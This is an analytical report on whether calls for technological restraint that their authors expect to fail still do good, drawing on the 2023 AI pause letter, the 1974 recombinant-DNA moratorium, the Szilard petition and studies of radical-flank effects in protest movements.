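# The strategic value of safety warnings their authors expect to fail

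## What is a warning expected to fail, and how could it still do good?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Almost 32,000 people eventually signed this "pause letter", but no laboratory paused. In an interview six months after the letter was published, the institute's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said that he had never expected an immediate pause and was "overwhelmed by the success of the letter" in starting a public conversation (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*).

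Scientists and campaigners have also asked for restraint over other technologies, including the atomic bomb and nanotechnology. Defenders of these requests often reason as Tegmark does, that even a refused request can leave the world safer than silence would have. In this report, a *call for restraint* is a public request that someone stop, pause, slow or forgo developing or using a technology. A *warning expected to fail* is a call for restraint whose authors, when they issue it, think it unlikely that anyone will grant the request. The *direct effect* of a call is any restraint that happens because of the request. An *indirect effect* is anything else that follows from the request, such as a changed norm, a later law, new research or a backlash.

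The words "when they issue it" matter because people revise their expectations afterwards. Tegmark spoke in September 2023, when everybody knew that the laboratories had carried on. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated nine days after the letter, describes an actual pause by the competing companies as the "central hope". The two statements are compatible, since people can hope for things they don't expect. But a forecast made before the outcome is better evidence of what someone expected than a later recollection.

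An ordinary failed request, which its authors expected to succeed, may have the same indirect effects as a warning expected to fail, but nobody was counting on them. People who issue a warning they expect to fail would still be glad to see it heeded, whereas people who bluff don't want what they ask for. Someone who demands a ban in order to settle for a licensing scheme, for example, is bluffing if they would be dismayed to get the ban.

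The long shot is harder to separate from a warning expected to fail, because its authors also expect a no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause has one chance in a hundred of happening and would prevent harm worth 1,000 units. The direct effect of the request is then worth 10 units, and if the downsides of asking come to less than that, it needs no other justification. This argument depends on the 1 per cent chance of success, whereas the claim to be tested here is that asking does good in the other 99 cases. Many real warnings probably rest on both grounds.

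### Three routes from a refusal to some good

Defenders point to changed norms, later regulation and new research fields. Each of these outcomes depends on a series of steps, and the whole series can be much less likely to succeed than any single step. If four independent steps each have a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 24 per cent.

Tegmark's account is about norms. He told Albergotti that people were anxious about AI but kept quiet "out of fear of being branded Luddite scaremongers", and that he wanted the letter to make them feel safe talking. For that to work, people must already be worried in private. The warning must then make their worry common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. An official who reads an article warning about AI alone learns little about whether her colleagues would laugh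 at her, but she learns much more if she sees thousands of signatures and knows that her colleagues have seen them too. People who had been silent must then begin to speak, and their speaking must widen the *Overton window*, the range of policies that someone can propose in public without being dismissed immediately. Finally, this must change some decision.

This chain would fail at its first step if anonymous polls from before the warning found little worry. It would fail at a later step if the people talking afterwards were the same ones who had talked before, or if newcomers met as much ridicule as earlier speakers had. If talk grows but the proposals in front of legislators stay the same, the warning has changed only conversation. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the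 pause letter, voiced a similar fear, complaining of "a lot of talk" and no new laws.

Norms may also shift because a demand for a halt can make a demand for licences look moderate. Researchers of social movements study this possibility as the *radical-flank effect*, the change that a movement's extreme wing causes in support for its moderates.

To influence later regulation, a refused request has to leave lawmakers something more durable than a mood, such as a draft, a list of measures or an expert whom a committee knows to call. Besides a halt, the pause letter called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Such a list has to stay in circulation until a *policy window* opens, a short period, often after a shock, when a stuck proposal can become law. Lawmakers then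 have to use the list and write a rule that binds somebody.

The best evidence for this route is a document, such as a committee minute or a drafter's written recollection, that names the warning as a source. The evidence against it would be that the provision already stood in drafts from before the warning, or that lawmakers worked from other texts throughout the window. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), a review of the year after the letter, ranks the European Union's AI Act first in importance among the regulatory developments. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so the letter could have influenced only what negotiators changed after March 2023.

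A warning starts a research field if it reaches people with the skills to work on the danger and some of them change their plans because of it. They then need funding and jobs, or they will leave. Their results must also reduce the danger, and they may not, because knowledge about a hazard can also help the people who are building it. Starting a field is probably the easiest of the routes to check, because papers and grants are dated. If their number was already growing at the same rate before the warning, or if the field's founders name another influence, the warning did not start the field. If developers ignore the results, or use them only to go faster, the field does not do the good that its defenders claim.

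### What would have happened anyway

Crediting a warning with any of this requires comparing what happened with the *counterfactual*, what would have happened if its authors had kept silent. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and it is especially hard to estimate for warnings because people tend to issue them when concern is already rising. For example, a startling new product can lead experts to write letters and ministers to call meetings. Even if the meetings come after the letters, they might have happened anyway.

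The Future of Life Institute's six-month review lists what had happened "since then": the EU had strengthened its draft law, Congress had held hearings, the White House had convened emergency meetings, and polls had found wide public concern. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credits the letter more directly, saying it "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". But GPT-4 had come out in the same month as the letter, and ChatGPT less than four months before it, so millions of people were forming their own impressions of the technology. In the week of the letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy also asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases.

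Tegmark's explanation of the pause letter's success weakens the case for the letter. If there was "a huge amount of pent up anxiety", some other letter, speech or resignation might have released it a few weeks later. In that case, the pause letter only made this happen a few weeks sooner, though that may still have been worthwhile.

Some evidence that a warning had an effect is stronger than the fact that action followed it. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its AI ethics principles. If so, an organization outside the campaign found the letter useful, although urging governments to act is far short of passing a law. Other evidence would be a change in the trend of polls or bills at the date of a warning, or slower action in countries whose newspapers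 barely covered it.

Critics of a warning, like its defenders, need to consider what would have happened without it. Aguirre, who directs the institute, wrote that "if anything" the companies had sped up in the year after the letter, but that alone does not show that the letter made them do so. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the authors had undermined their credibility with AI developers and that the letter "hurts the cause". He may be right, but his impression alone does not establish that the letter had this effect.

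The more time passes after a warning, the harder it is to attribute later events to it. In July 2026 employees of leading AI laboratories published an open letter about "pacing" the development of AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for choosing that word over "pause, slowdown or shutdown", and for asking for groundwork for a future intervention rather than an immediate one. A defender of the 2023 letter could see this as a delayed effect of it, though a critic could reply that the employees deliberately avoided its central word, "pause". Both have only the order of events as evidence, and more than three years of rapid progress in AI separate the two letters.

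### Which warnings people remember

Someone who is careful about causes can still start from an unrepresentative set of cases. When people ignore a warning and disaster follows, the story has a moral and is retold, but if nothing happens, nobody has much reason to mention the warning again. If people heed a warning and nothing happens, it is often impossible to tell whether the danger was real. Campaigners naturally choose the stories with a moral. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), the newsletter that announced the pause letter, also presented as relevant today the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists of the American atomic bomb project argued in 1945 against an unannounced atomic attack on Japan.

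Scholarly collections can have the same bias. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a series of case studies from the European Environment Agency, consists mostly of cases in which early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Hansen and Tickner call these cases "false negatives" in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Anyone who took them for a fair sample would conclude that warnings are nearly always right.

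The remedy is to choose cases without regard to how they turned out. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came close to this in a book summarised in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies over technology and health, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a list Edward Lawless had published in 1977, and checked each against later knowledge. Eighteen of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Alarms that began with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than alarms from government agents or citizen groups. The amount of hype in the press made no difference to the odds that an alarm was true.

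Eighteen out of 31 is much worse than the retold cases suggest, but the figure does not apply directly to calls for restraint. Mazur's cases had all become public controversies, so they exclude warnings that nobody noticed. Mazur also judged whether each warning was true, not whether issuing it did any good. The selection is probably worse for judging whether warnings did good, because historians seldom write about warnings that changed nothing.

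### The biologists' moratorium of 1974

Some calls for restraint succeed directly. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They feared that *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and in most genetics laboratories, might pick up genes for antibiotic resistance or from a tumour virus and then spread. Despite protests, every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*. The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under safety rules.

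The signers had not been sure their request would succeed. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who reports that David Baltimore doubted whether so small a group could bring about a moratorium, since there was no precedent. Because the signers were uncertain rather than expecting to fail, their request is useful here mainly for showing what makes agreement more likely.

The committee invited colleagues to "join" its members in holding back, so the request also applied to the people making it. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had recently spliced antibiotic-resistance genes together and put them into *E. coli*, both signed. The committee's chairman, Paul Berg, had postponed an experiment of his own in 1971 after a colleague telephoned with objections, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The institute's staff, by contrast, wrote the pause letter in consultation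 with academics and the heads of campaigning organisations, and addressed it to companies they did not run.

The biologists also kept their list short. They asked for a halt to two types of experiment: building new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on) that could give antibiotic resistance or toxins to strains that lacked them, and linking the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. For a third type, which joined animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. Baltimore later explained, in a passage that Grace reproduces, that the arguments about this third type were more convoluted and that pressing them would have made it harder to get the statement accepted.

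The field was also small. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that this made voluntary agreement easier, and that fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. The small number of laboratories cannot be the whole explanation, because the Future of Life Institute described its own call as directed at "a very small pool of actors", and those actors refused. The length of the halt cannot explain the difference either, since it was about half a year in both cases. Money looks more important. The biologists risked delay and losing credit for being first, whereas the AI companies had products to sell, and Berg believes the prospect of commercial use later ended interest in banning recombinant-DNA research. The biologists also shared a funder, the US National Institutes of Health, which could withhold grants from anyone who broke the later safety rules,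 though nobody enforced the moratorium itself. Because all these conditions were present together in a single case, it is a guess how much each one mattered.

The institute cited Asilomar as its precedent in 2023. Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the institute's earlier work on AI principles, which began with an invitation-only conference, copied problematic aspects of the Asilomar model.

Scientists agreed to the moratorium, but that makes it no easier to tell what would have happened without it, or whether it did good. The feared organisms never appeared, and Berg later said that "we overestimated the risks", though he still thought caution was sensible given how little anyone knew. Grace counts better laboratory safety among the gains and less attention to natural bioweapons among the probable losses. Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health in those years, describes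 half a decade of recriminations after Asilomar, in which opponents of the research sought court injunctions and legislators drafted bills to govern laboratories, though none of those in Congress became law.

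## What did the authors expect, and what did they want instead?

The biologists who asked for a moratorium in 1974 did not know what answer they would get, but Leo Szilard seems to have thought his petition would probably fail. Szilard was a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1945 he was collecting signatures for a petition to the President against using the bomb on Japan at that stage of the war. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) urged colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two of the project's sites, to sign "however small the chance might be" that the petition would influence events. He thought it important that many of the scientists go "clearly and unmistakably on record" as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds.

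Szilard wrote this about a month before the United States bombed Hiroshima, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. He was also writing to people whose signatures he wanted, and he had reason to sound hopeful. That makes his admission more credible than the same words from someone explaining a failure. Still, "however small" doesn't specify how small the chance was, so reading it as a forecast of refusal goes a little further than Szilard did.

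Szilard's choice of arguments also suggests that changing the President's mind was not his main aim. He thought the President might well decide largely on grounds of expediency, yet he rested the petition on "purely moral considerations". His stated reason was practical. Arguments from expediency could go either way, and weighing them would take a thorough analysis of America's position after the war, which would not fit in a short petition. Even so, he would hardly have left out the considerations most likely to move the President if persuading him had been the main goal.

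Szilard still urged his colleagues to sign, appealing to their consistency. Many of them held that individual Germans shared the guilt for Germany's crimes because they had not protested. Szilard found it hardly acceptable for those Germans to plead that protest would have achieved nothing, even though they would have risked life and liberty, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge of atomic work. A scientist who rejected this excuse from people with far more to lose could not consistently use it himself. Szilard also thought secrecy added to the scientists' responsibility, because the American public did not know there was a choice to make, so only people inside the project could form an opinion and declare it.

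This argument defeats one excuse for silence, that protest is useless. It does not show that using the bomb was wrong, and a scientist who believed that the bomb would shorten the war and save lives had nothing to protest against. It also doesn't answer someone who keeps quiet because speaking would do damage, for instance by driving away allies. And it depends on the premise that people who stay silent about a wrong can come to share in it. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, holds that they sometimes do, and gives the example of people who know of negligence or crime in their company or organisation and say nothing. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, who knew about the bomb because they were building it, resemble those insiders much more closely than someone who has read about AI in a newspaper does.

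The petition was not public, so it was not quite a call for restraint. Its covering letter is marked "SECRET", and the copy in the US National Archives has a declassification stamp dated November 1961. Newspapers could not report the petition, so for the time being it could not influence public opinion. If the President was also unlikely to listen, the signers could count on little more than being on record. But Szilard wanted "a large number" of names, which would hardly matter if signing were only a question of each person's conscience. He probably had in mind a reader to whom the number would matter, whether a President or a historian, though he did not say so.

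### What the signatories of the pause letter hoped for

There is much more testimony about the pause letter, nearly all of it from after publication. The fullest comes from *Why They're Worried*, which Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote for an MIT course that spring. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, hoping that more of these would reply. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 signatories and offered a short online form to people without time for an interview. Participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

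Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Some liked the idea anyway. Peter Reiner, who teaches psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to step back and let everybody breathe. Others disagreed with the request. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought it was the wrong request, made for the wrong reasons, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. A large majority did not share the fears of catastrophe in parts of the letter.

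They did agree that AI development was going too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, was more worried by haste in AI than in other software. Programmers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he said that with powerful AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right". Phillip Isola of MIT said many people hold the opposing view for pragmatic reasons. They think regulation has to wait for the first catastrophe because nobody can easily foresee the consequences. If Rosman is right, waiting is a bad plan, and a warning has to come before there is much evidence to support it.

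Some signatories hoped to help the developers. They thought the companies were caught in a race that none could leave on its own, and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause improbable partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. An outside demand could give a manager who already wanted to delay a release a reason to offer investors. Reiner said the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have rushed faster, but he believed they had slowed down. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, thought the opposite. Perilli did not believe this approach would work. He argued that people who believe they have a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence will not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

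Perilli hoped for attention from the press and regulators, and thought nothing else could have attracted as much. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, signed to draw attention to the risks. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," he said. "Regulators will." John Edwards of Aston Business School doubted that regulators would do much with the attention, saying that governments generally fail to understand technology except as a source of tax revenue. Isola was encouraged by how quickly the US government was moving. He expected the Biden administration to "probably mess it up", but preferred that to it ignoring the problem.

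The general public was the other audience. Baeza-Yates thought the letter was mistaken but signed it because its main signatories gave it "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. The researcher Joe Kwon said he would "be happy with side-effects" such as public attention to risks and proposed rules, even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, a programmer who did fear extinction and thought nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to build, said he would do a lot to "convince one person to take AI risks more seriously".

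Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased. It included only people who had signed, so it left out those who refused because they thought the request hopeless, and who might have had the better argument. About three in four of the emails led to no contribution. The interviews took place within about two months of the letter, when no laboratory had announced a halt, so the answers are partly recollections by people who had seen the request go unanswered. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to tidy up what they had said.

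These people only signed the letter, so even a representative sample of signers might not share its authors' expectations. An expert who receives a finished text, disagrees with half of it and signs for the publicity may well expect less from it than the people who drafted it. We also can't infer from these signers' views what people expected from later appeals such as the AI laboratory employees' letter of July 2026, which had different authors and signers and made a different request.

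### Musk, Tegmark and the problem of hindsight

At a technology conference in France on 16 June 2023, Elon Musk, probably the letter's most famous signatory, said that he had not thought anyone would agree to a pause but had wanted to say, "for the record", that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Musk, too, had signed the letter but not written it. Tegmark's statement matters more because he led the organisation that wrote the letter, but it came three months later, in September 2023.

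Both men had a reason to say such things by then, because someone whose request has failed looks less foolish if he never expected it to succeed. Before the outcome is known, campaigners have the opposite incentive, since predicting defeat makes it more likely. In the interview with Albergotti, Tegmark complained of a "disturbing defeatism" about AI and compared it to psychological warfare that persuades a country its defeat is inevitable. Given that view, he would not have told the public in March 2023 that he expected the companies to refuse, even if he did. The "central hope" in the institute's FAQ is therefore weak evidence that its leaders thought a pause likely.

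Tegmark's comments before publication are more useful. In a podcast he recorded a few hours before the letter came out, he described a coordinated global pause as the only chance of making the changes he thought necessary, because safety research was falling so far behind. He also thought it was possible to slow the race if public pressure grew strong enough for every country to see that an out-of-control AI system would be bad for all of them. He complained that lobbyists for the largest technology companies had more control over policy than policymakers had over the companies.

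His remarks on the podcast are consistent with what he said six months later, and his complaint about lobbyists even suggests that he did not expect the companies to volunteer. But they don't confirm his later account, because he was talking about what was possible and what was needed, and someone who privately gave the letter a one-in-three chance could have said the same things.

Tegmark later told Albergotti only that he had never expected an *immediate* pause. In the same conversation, he said that if politicians listened to their voters, there would be safety standards, and that these would bring about a pause because companies would have to wait until they could meet them. So he still expected a pause, but later and through governments. On this reading, he expected the letter to fail in its request that laboratories pause for six months, but saw it as the start of a longer campaign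 for much the same end.

At least one outsider took the letter that way at the time. In March 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on another podcast that the people behind it had "intended it, probably, as a conversation starter", as Mollman reports. Pichai was guessing at other people's motives, and he ran one of the companies that the letter asked to stop, so he had an interest in not taking the request literally. Still, his remark shows that a refusal was easy to foresee, as do the objections of critics whom Mollman quotes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had left Google that year to warn about it, thought a pause made no sense because the research would then happen in China. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called the request "not plausibly implementable". Given such objections from informed people, it would have been odd for the letter's authors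 to count on success.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who backed the letter, gave yet another reason in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published in September 2023. He wanted to publicise AI experts' growing fears and "to see how people responded". He was surprised to find that the public wanted regulation even more than he had realised. For Tallinn, the letter was partly a test of public opinion. Such a test can succeed whatever the laboratories do, because campaigners who learn how much support they have can better decide what to ask for next. He too was speaking afterwards, when he already knew that the response had been favourable.

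### Going on record

Winfield signed to get regulators moving, so he would have had no reason to sign if he had known for certain that nobody would ever act differently because of the letter. Reiner's hope of giving cautious companies some cover, Kwon's side effects and Tallinn's probe would also fail as reasons. All of these motives are strategic, meaning that they depend on somebody's reaction, and evidence about what warnings do can show them to be mistaken. Szilard's argument would still hold, because it is about the guilt of those who stay silent. Musk's "for the record" may belong with it, though a single remark on a conference stage is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

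People have long disagreed about whether this reason is a good one. In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, an essay that first appeared in 1979, Hill (1991) considers cases where the wrongdoers will not change course, protest may be risky for the protester, and its long-range effects on others may be negligible or may include as much harm as help. Some people say that one must speak even so, and admire those who denounce an injustice at their own risk whether or not any net good comes of it. Others think such a protest is foolish, and suspect the protester of a self-righteous wish to be, or to look, morally "pure". Hill finds the critics' view easy enough to understand, since they judge acts, including speech, by their probable consequences. The admirers' view is harder to understand, because they have to explain what the protest is for if it is not for its results.

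In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Edmund Tweedy Flanigan describes protest as a way of saying "no". He argues that saying no can be the fitting response to a wrong, just as gratitude is the fitting response to a kindness, and people do not thank a friend in order to get more favours. One of his examples is the White Rose, a group that distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942 and whose members were killed for it. They were, in effect, the kind of Germans Szilard wished there had been more of. Flanigan holds that their protest was worthwhile even though it did not end the regime.

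Flanigan had worked the idea out earlier, in the journal *Mind*, on a harder case in which the protester uses force. Flanigan (2023) imagines an attacker so strong that nothing the victim does can prevent the harm. The usual principles of self-defence permit the victim to hurt the attacker only if doing so is effective and necessary. A hopeless punch is neither, yet most people feel that the victim may throw it. Several philosophers have replied that the punch defends the victim's honour, dignity or moral standing. Flanigan objects that nobody can lose their dignity or moral standing, so it is hard to see how violence could defend them. Flanigan adds that if an affront to someone's standing were grave enough to justify serious violence, victims of ordinary assaults, who suffer the same affront, could hit back much harder than people normally think they may. Flanigan concludes that the punch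 expresses a rejection of the wrong rather than defending anything, and is justified when and because it is a fitting way to express that rejection.

The same paper cautions against being sure that resistance is futile. While enslaved, Frederick Douglass told the "slave breaker" Covey that he meant to resist "come what might". Douglass had good reason to expect to lose in the end, but Covey failed to beat him that time and never harmed him again.

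A warning about technology is much easier to justify than a punch in one respect, because a petition injures nobody directly and so does not have to pass the tests for permissible violence. But it is harder to justify in another respect. The victim of an assault knows that a wrong is happening, while people who warn about a technology usually object to a harm that may never come. If they have misjudged the danger, there may have been no wrong to reject. Someone defending the warning can reply that exposing people to a serious risk without their consent is already a wrong, however things turn out. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by reward), came close to this argument when he told Struckman and Kupiec that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not simply build one and let the public try it. This reply still requires the risk to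 be real, so people who go on record must still defend their view of how dangerous the technology is.

Flanigan also argues that protesters must address those responsible for the wrong and respond in a way that is both proportionate and adequate to it. The pause letter meets the first condition well, since it named the laboratories. But a protest should also object to what the protester actually rejects, which is awkward for many of the letter's signatories. Szilard's petition was short and made a single moral point, and he asked his colleagues to read his covering letter as well before they signed. Vardi signed the pause letter although he rejected almost every line of it. He defended his signature as a way of drawing attention to AI, which made sense, but it was close to false as a record of what he believed. A page of his own would have been far more accurate, but far fewer people would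 have read it.

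## Do radical groups help or hurt the moderates in their own movement?

The idea that a call for a halt can help campaigners with more moderate demands comes from research on the *radical flank* of a movement, its more extreme wing. The sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study radical flanks systematically, in a 1984 article and a 1988 book about the American civil rights movement. He later wrote in *Radical Flank Effects* that a group counts as radical or moderate according to how legitimate outsiders find its aims, rhetoric and tactics, so the same group can be radical in one decade and moderate in the next.

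### Who paid for the civil rights movement

Haines tested the popular belief that Black radicals had done the movement more harm than good. He tracked the money it received from outside individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations, companies and government. If radicals had frightened off white sympathisers, the moderates' outside income should have fallen as radicalism grew.

*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of Haines's book, describes how Haines ranked seven organisations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League was at the moderate end, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, with the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end. He then collected income figures for 1952 to 1970. The moderates' outside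 income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He argued that they had also helped the moderates win legislation, since Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and both laws met long-standing demands of the moderates.

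The figures are weak because Haines had to estimate 46 per cent of the outside income or leave it blank. Morgan also points out that Haines credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but had no income data for either group.

Even complete figures would have several possible explanations. Sit-ins, marches and court cases were keeping civil rights in the news, so donors may have been responding to the cause itself and might have given to the NAACP even if no more radical group had existed. Americans were also getting richer, so charities of many kinds could expect larger gifts. Some donors who disliked the turn to Black Power after 1965 probably moved their money from SNCC to an older organisation, which helped the moderates but added nothing to the movement's total income. But that total grew too, so these transfers can't explain the whole increase.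 The timing also counts against Haines's explanation, because the moderates' income started to rise in 1957, three years before SNCC existed and well before the urban riots of the mid-1960s. He could answer that King's organisation, founded in 1957, already looked radical to white donors. Settling the matter would require comparing the moderates' income after particular radical episodes with that of similar charities outside the movement, and gaps in the records make that very hard.

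Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, object that Haines treated funding and support as success rather than as a means to it. They cite Omar Wasow's work on thousands of US counties in the 1960s and 1970s, which found that voters close to violent protests turned towards the Republicans, while nonviolent protests moved voters towards the Democrats. Militancy could therefore have raised money for the NAACP while making its allies lose elections.

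### Contrast and guilt by association

A radical flank could help moderates through a *contrast effect*, in which something looks more moderate beside something more extreme. This requires an onlooker to know of both groups, notice that they differ, and judge the moderates against the radicals rather than the status quo. Guilt by association hurts moderates because the onlooker treats the two groups as one movement, so dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone in it. The same news story can start both effects, and which is stronger may depend on whether the onlooker sees the groups as separate.

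Radicals can also help or hurt moderates in ways that don't depend on what onlookers think. Jo Freeman argued in 1975 that lesbian and socialist feminist groups had increased the bargaining power of mainstream organisations in the American women's movement. Radicals can also create a crisis that the authorities end by making a deal with the moderates. But a government may instead respond to radicals by repressing the moderates too.

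A group can be radical in its methods, in how much change it wants, or in its rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise. Nearly all the research tests the effect of radical methods, so its findings may not apply to a call for restraint, which is usually polite in method and radical only in what it asks for.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock studied armed groups, the most extreme kind of radical flank. They examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence, and recorded whether an armed group was active in the same country at the time. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result.

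| Armed group | Campaigns | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Within the movement | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Elsewhere in the country | 19 | 10 (53%) |

Of the campaigns with an armed flank, 46 per cent succeeded, against 60 per cent of those without one. If armed flanks made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in seven. When the researchers allowed for factors such as population and how democratic the country was, they again found no statistically significant effect, although every estimate was negative. They called their results only suggestive because the sample was small. Opposite effects might also have cancelled out, if armed groups protected marchers in one country and discredited them in another.

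They did find that campaigns with an armed flank were smaller, peaking at about 50,000 participants, compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one in countries of the same population. Since larger campaigns won more often, armed groups may do harm by keeping people at home. But low turnout may instead drive a movement's most desperate members to take up arms. Tompkins (2015), in *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns*, used a related dataset and found that violent flanks were associated with more repression and lower turnout after that repression, but not necessarily less progress towards the campaign's goals.

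These studies make it hard to claim that violence generally helps peaceful campaigners. But they are a poor guide to how much violence would hurt a group asking a democratic government to regulate a technology, because the risk of being shot affects whether people march against a dictator but not whether they support an AI licensing bill.

### What onlookers think after reading about a protest

Survey experiments better match the situation of a group trying to win over the public. Researchers write several versions of a news story about a protest, give each version to randomly chosen people, and compare what readers think afterwards.

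In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments about movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In all six, participants supported a movement less if it used extreme tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five, they also supported its central cause less, largely regardless of their earlier views. Participants thought the tactics immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters, and then identified with them less.

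If this is right, a radical flank could still help moderates, because people can turn against the radicals and towards the moderates at the same time. The damage to the cause is more serious, because a moderate group that gains donors while its policy loses voters has probably lost more than it gained.

Later experiments on climate protest have produced conflicting results about that damage. The largest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some read about a peaceful march, others about activists who occupied an office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops. The extreme actions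 also did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

In Germany, *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) compared readers' reactions to articles about two protests, one in a park beside the transport ministry and the other blocking the street next to it, but otherwise as similar as possible. On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the action fell from 8.0 to 5.9 when the protesters blocked the street. Support for their demands didn't change, and neither did feelings about Fridays for Future, the more moderate school-strike movement. The 1,698 participants were volunteers, two-thirds of them men, and further to the left than the German population. The researchers warn that one short article may be too weak to shift opinions formed by months of news about activists glued to roads. The French study had nearly five times as many participants and included worse behaviour,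 so it was more likely to detect a small loss.

Anthropocene Magazine (2025) reports two more experiments, by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK. Spray paint and blockades turned readers against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. With samples of that size, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

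### Do the moderates gain?

*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments designed to isolate the contrast effect. In the British one, 485 people read about students protesting against a university's decision to offer fewer sustainable dishes at its events. The main group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. Some participants read that a second group, SuperGreens, was also peaceful, while others read that it harassed people who ignored its petition and that its demonstration left a security guard injured. The description of PlanetVeg was identical in both versions, so any difference in how people rated it must have come from how SuperGreens behaved.

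Average support for PlanetVeg, measured by questions such as whether the reader would join its protests, was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. The difference is half a standard deviation, conventionally a medium-sized effect. To test whether comparison with a peaceful group hurt the radicals, the researchers also described a movement in which both groups were violent. SuperGreens had slightly less support beside a peaceful group than beside a violent one, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

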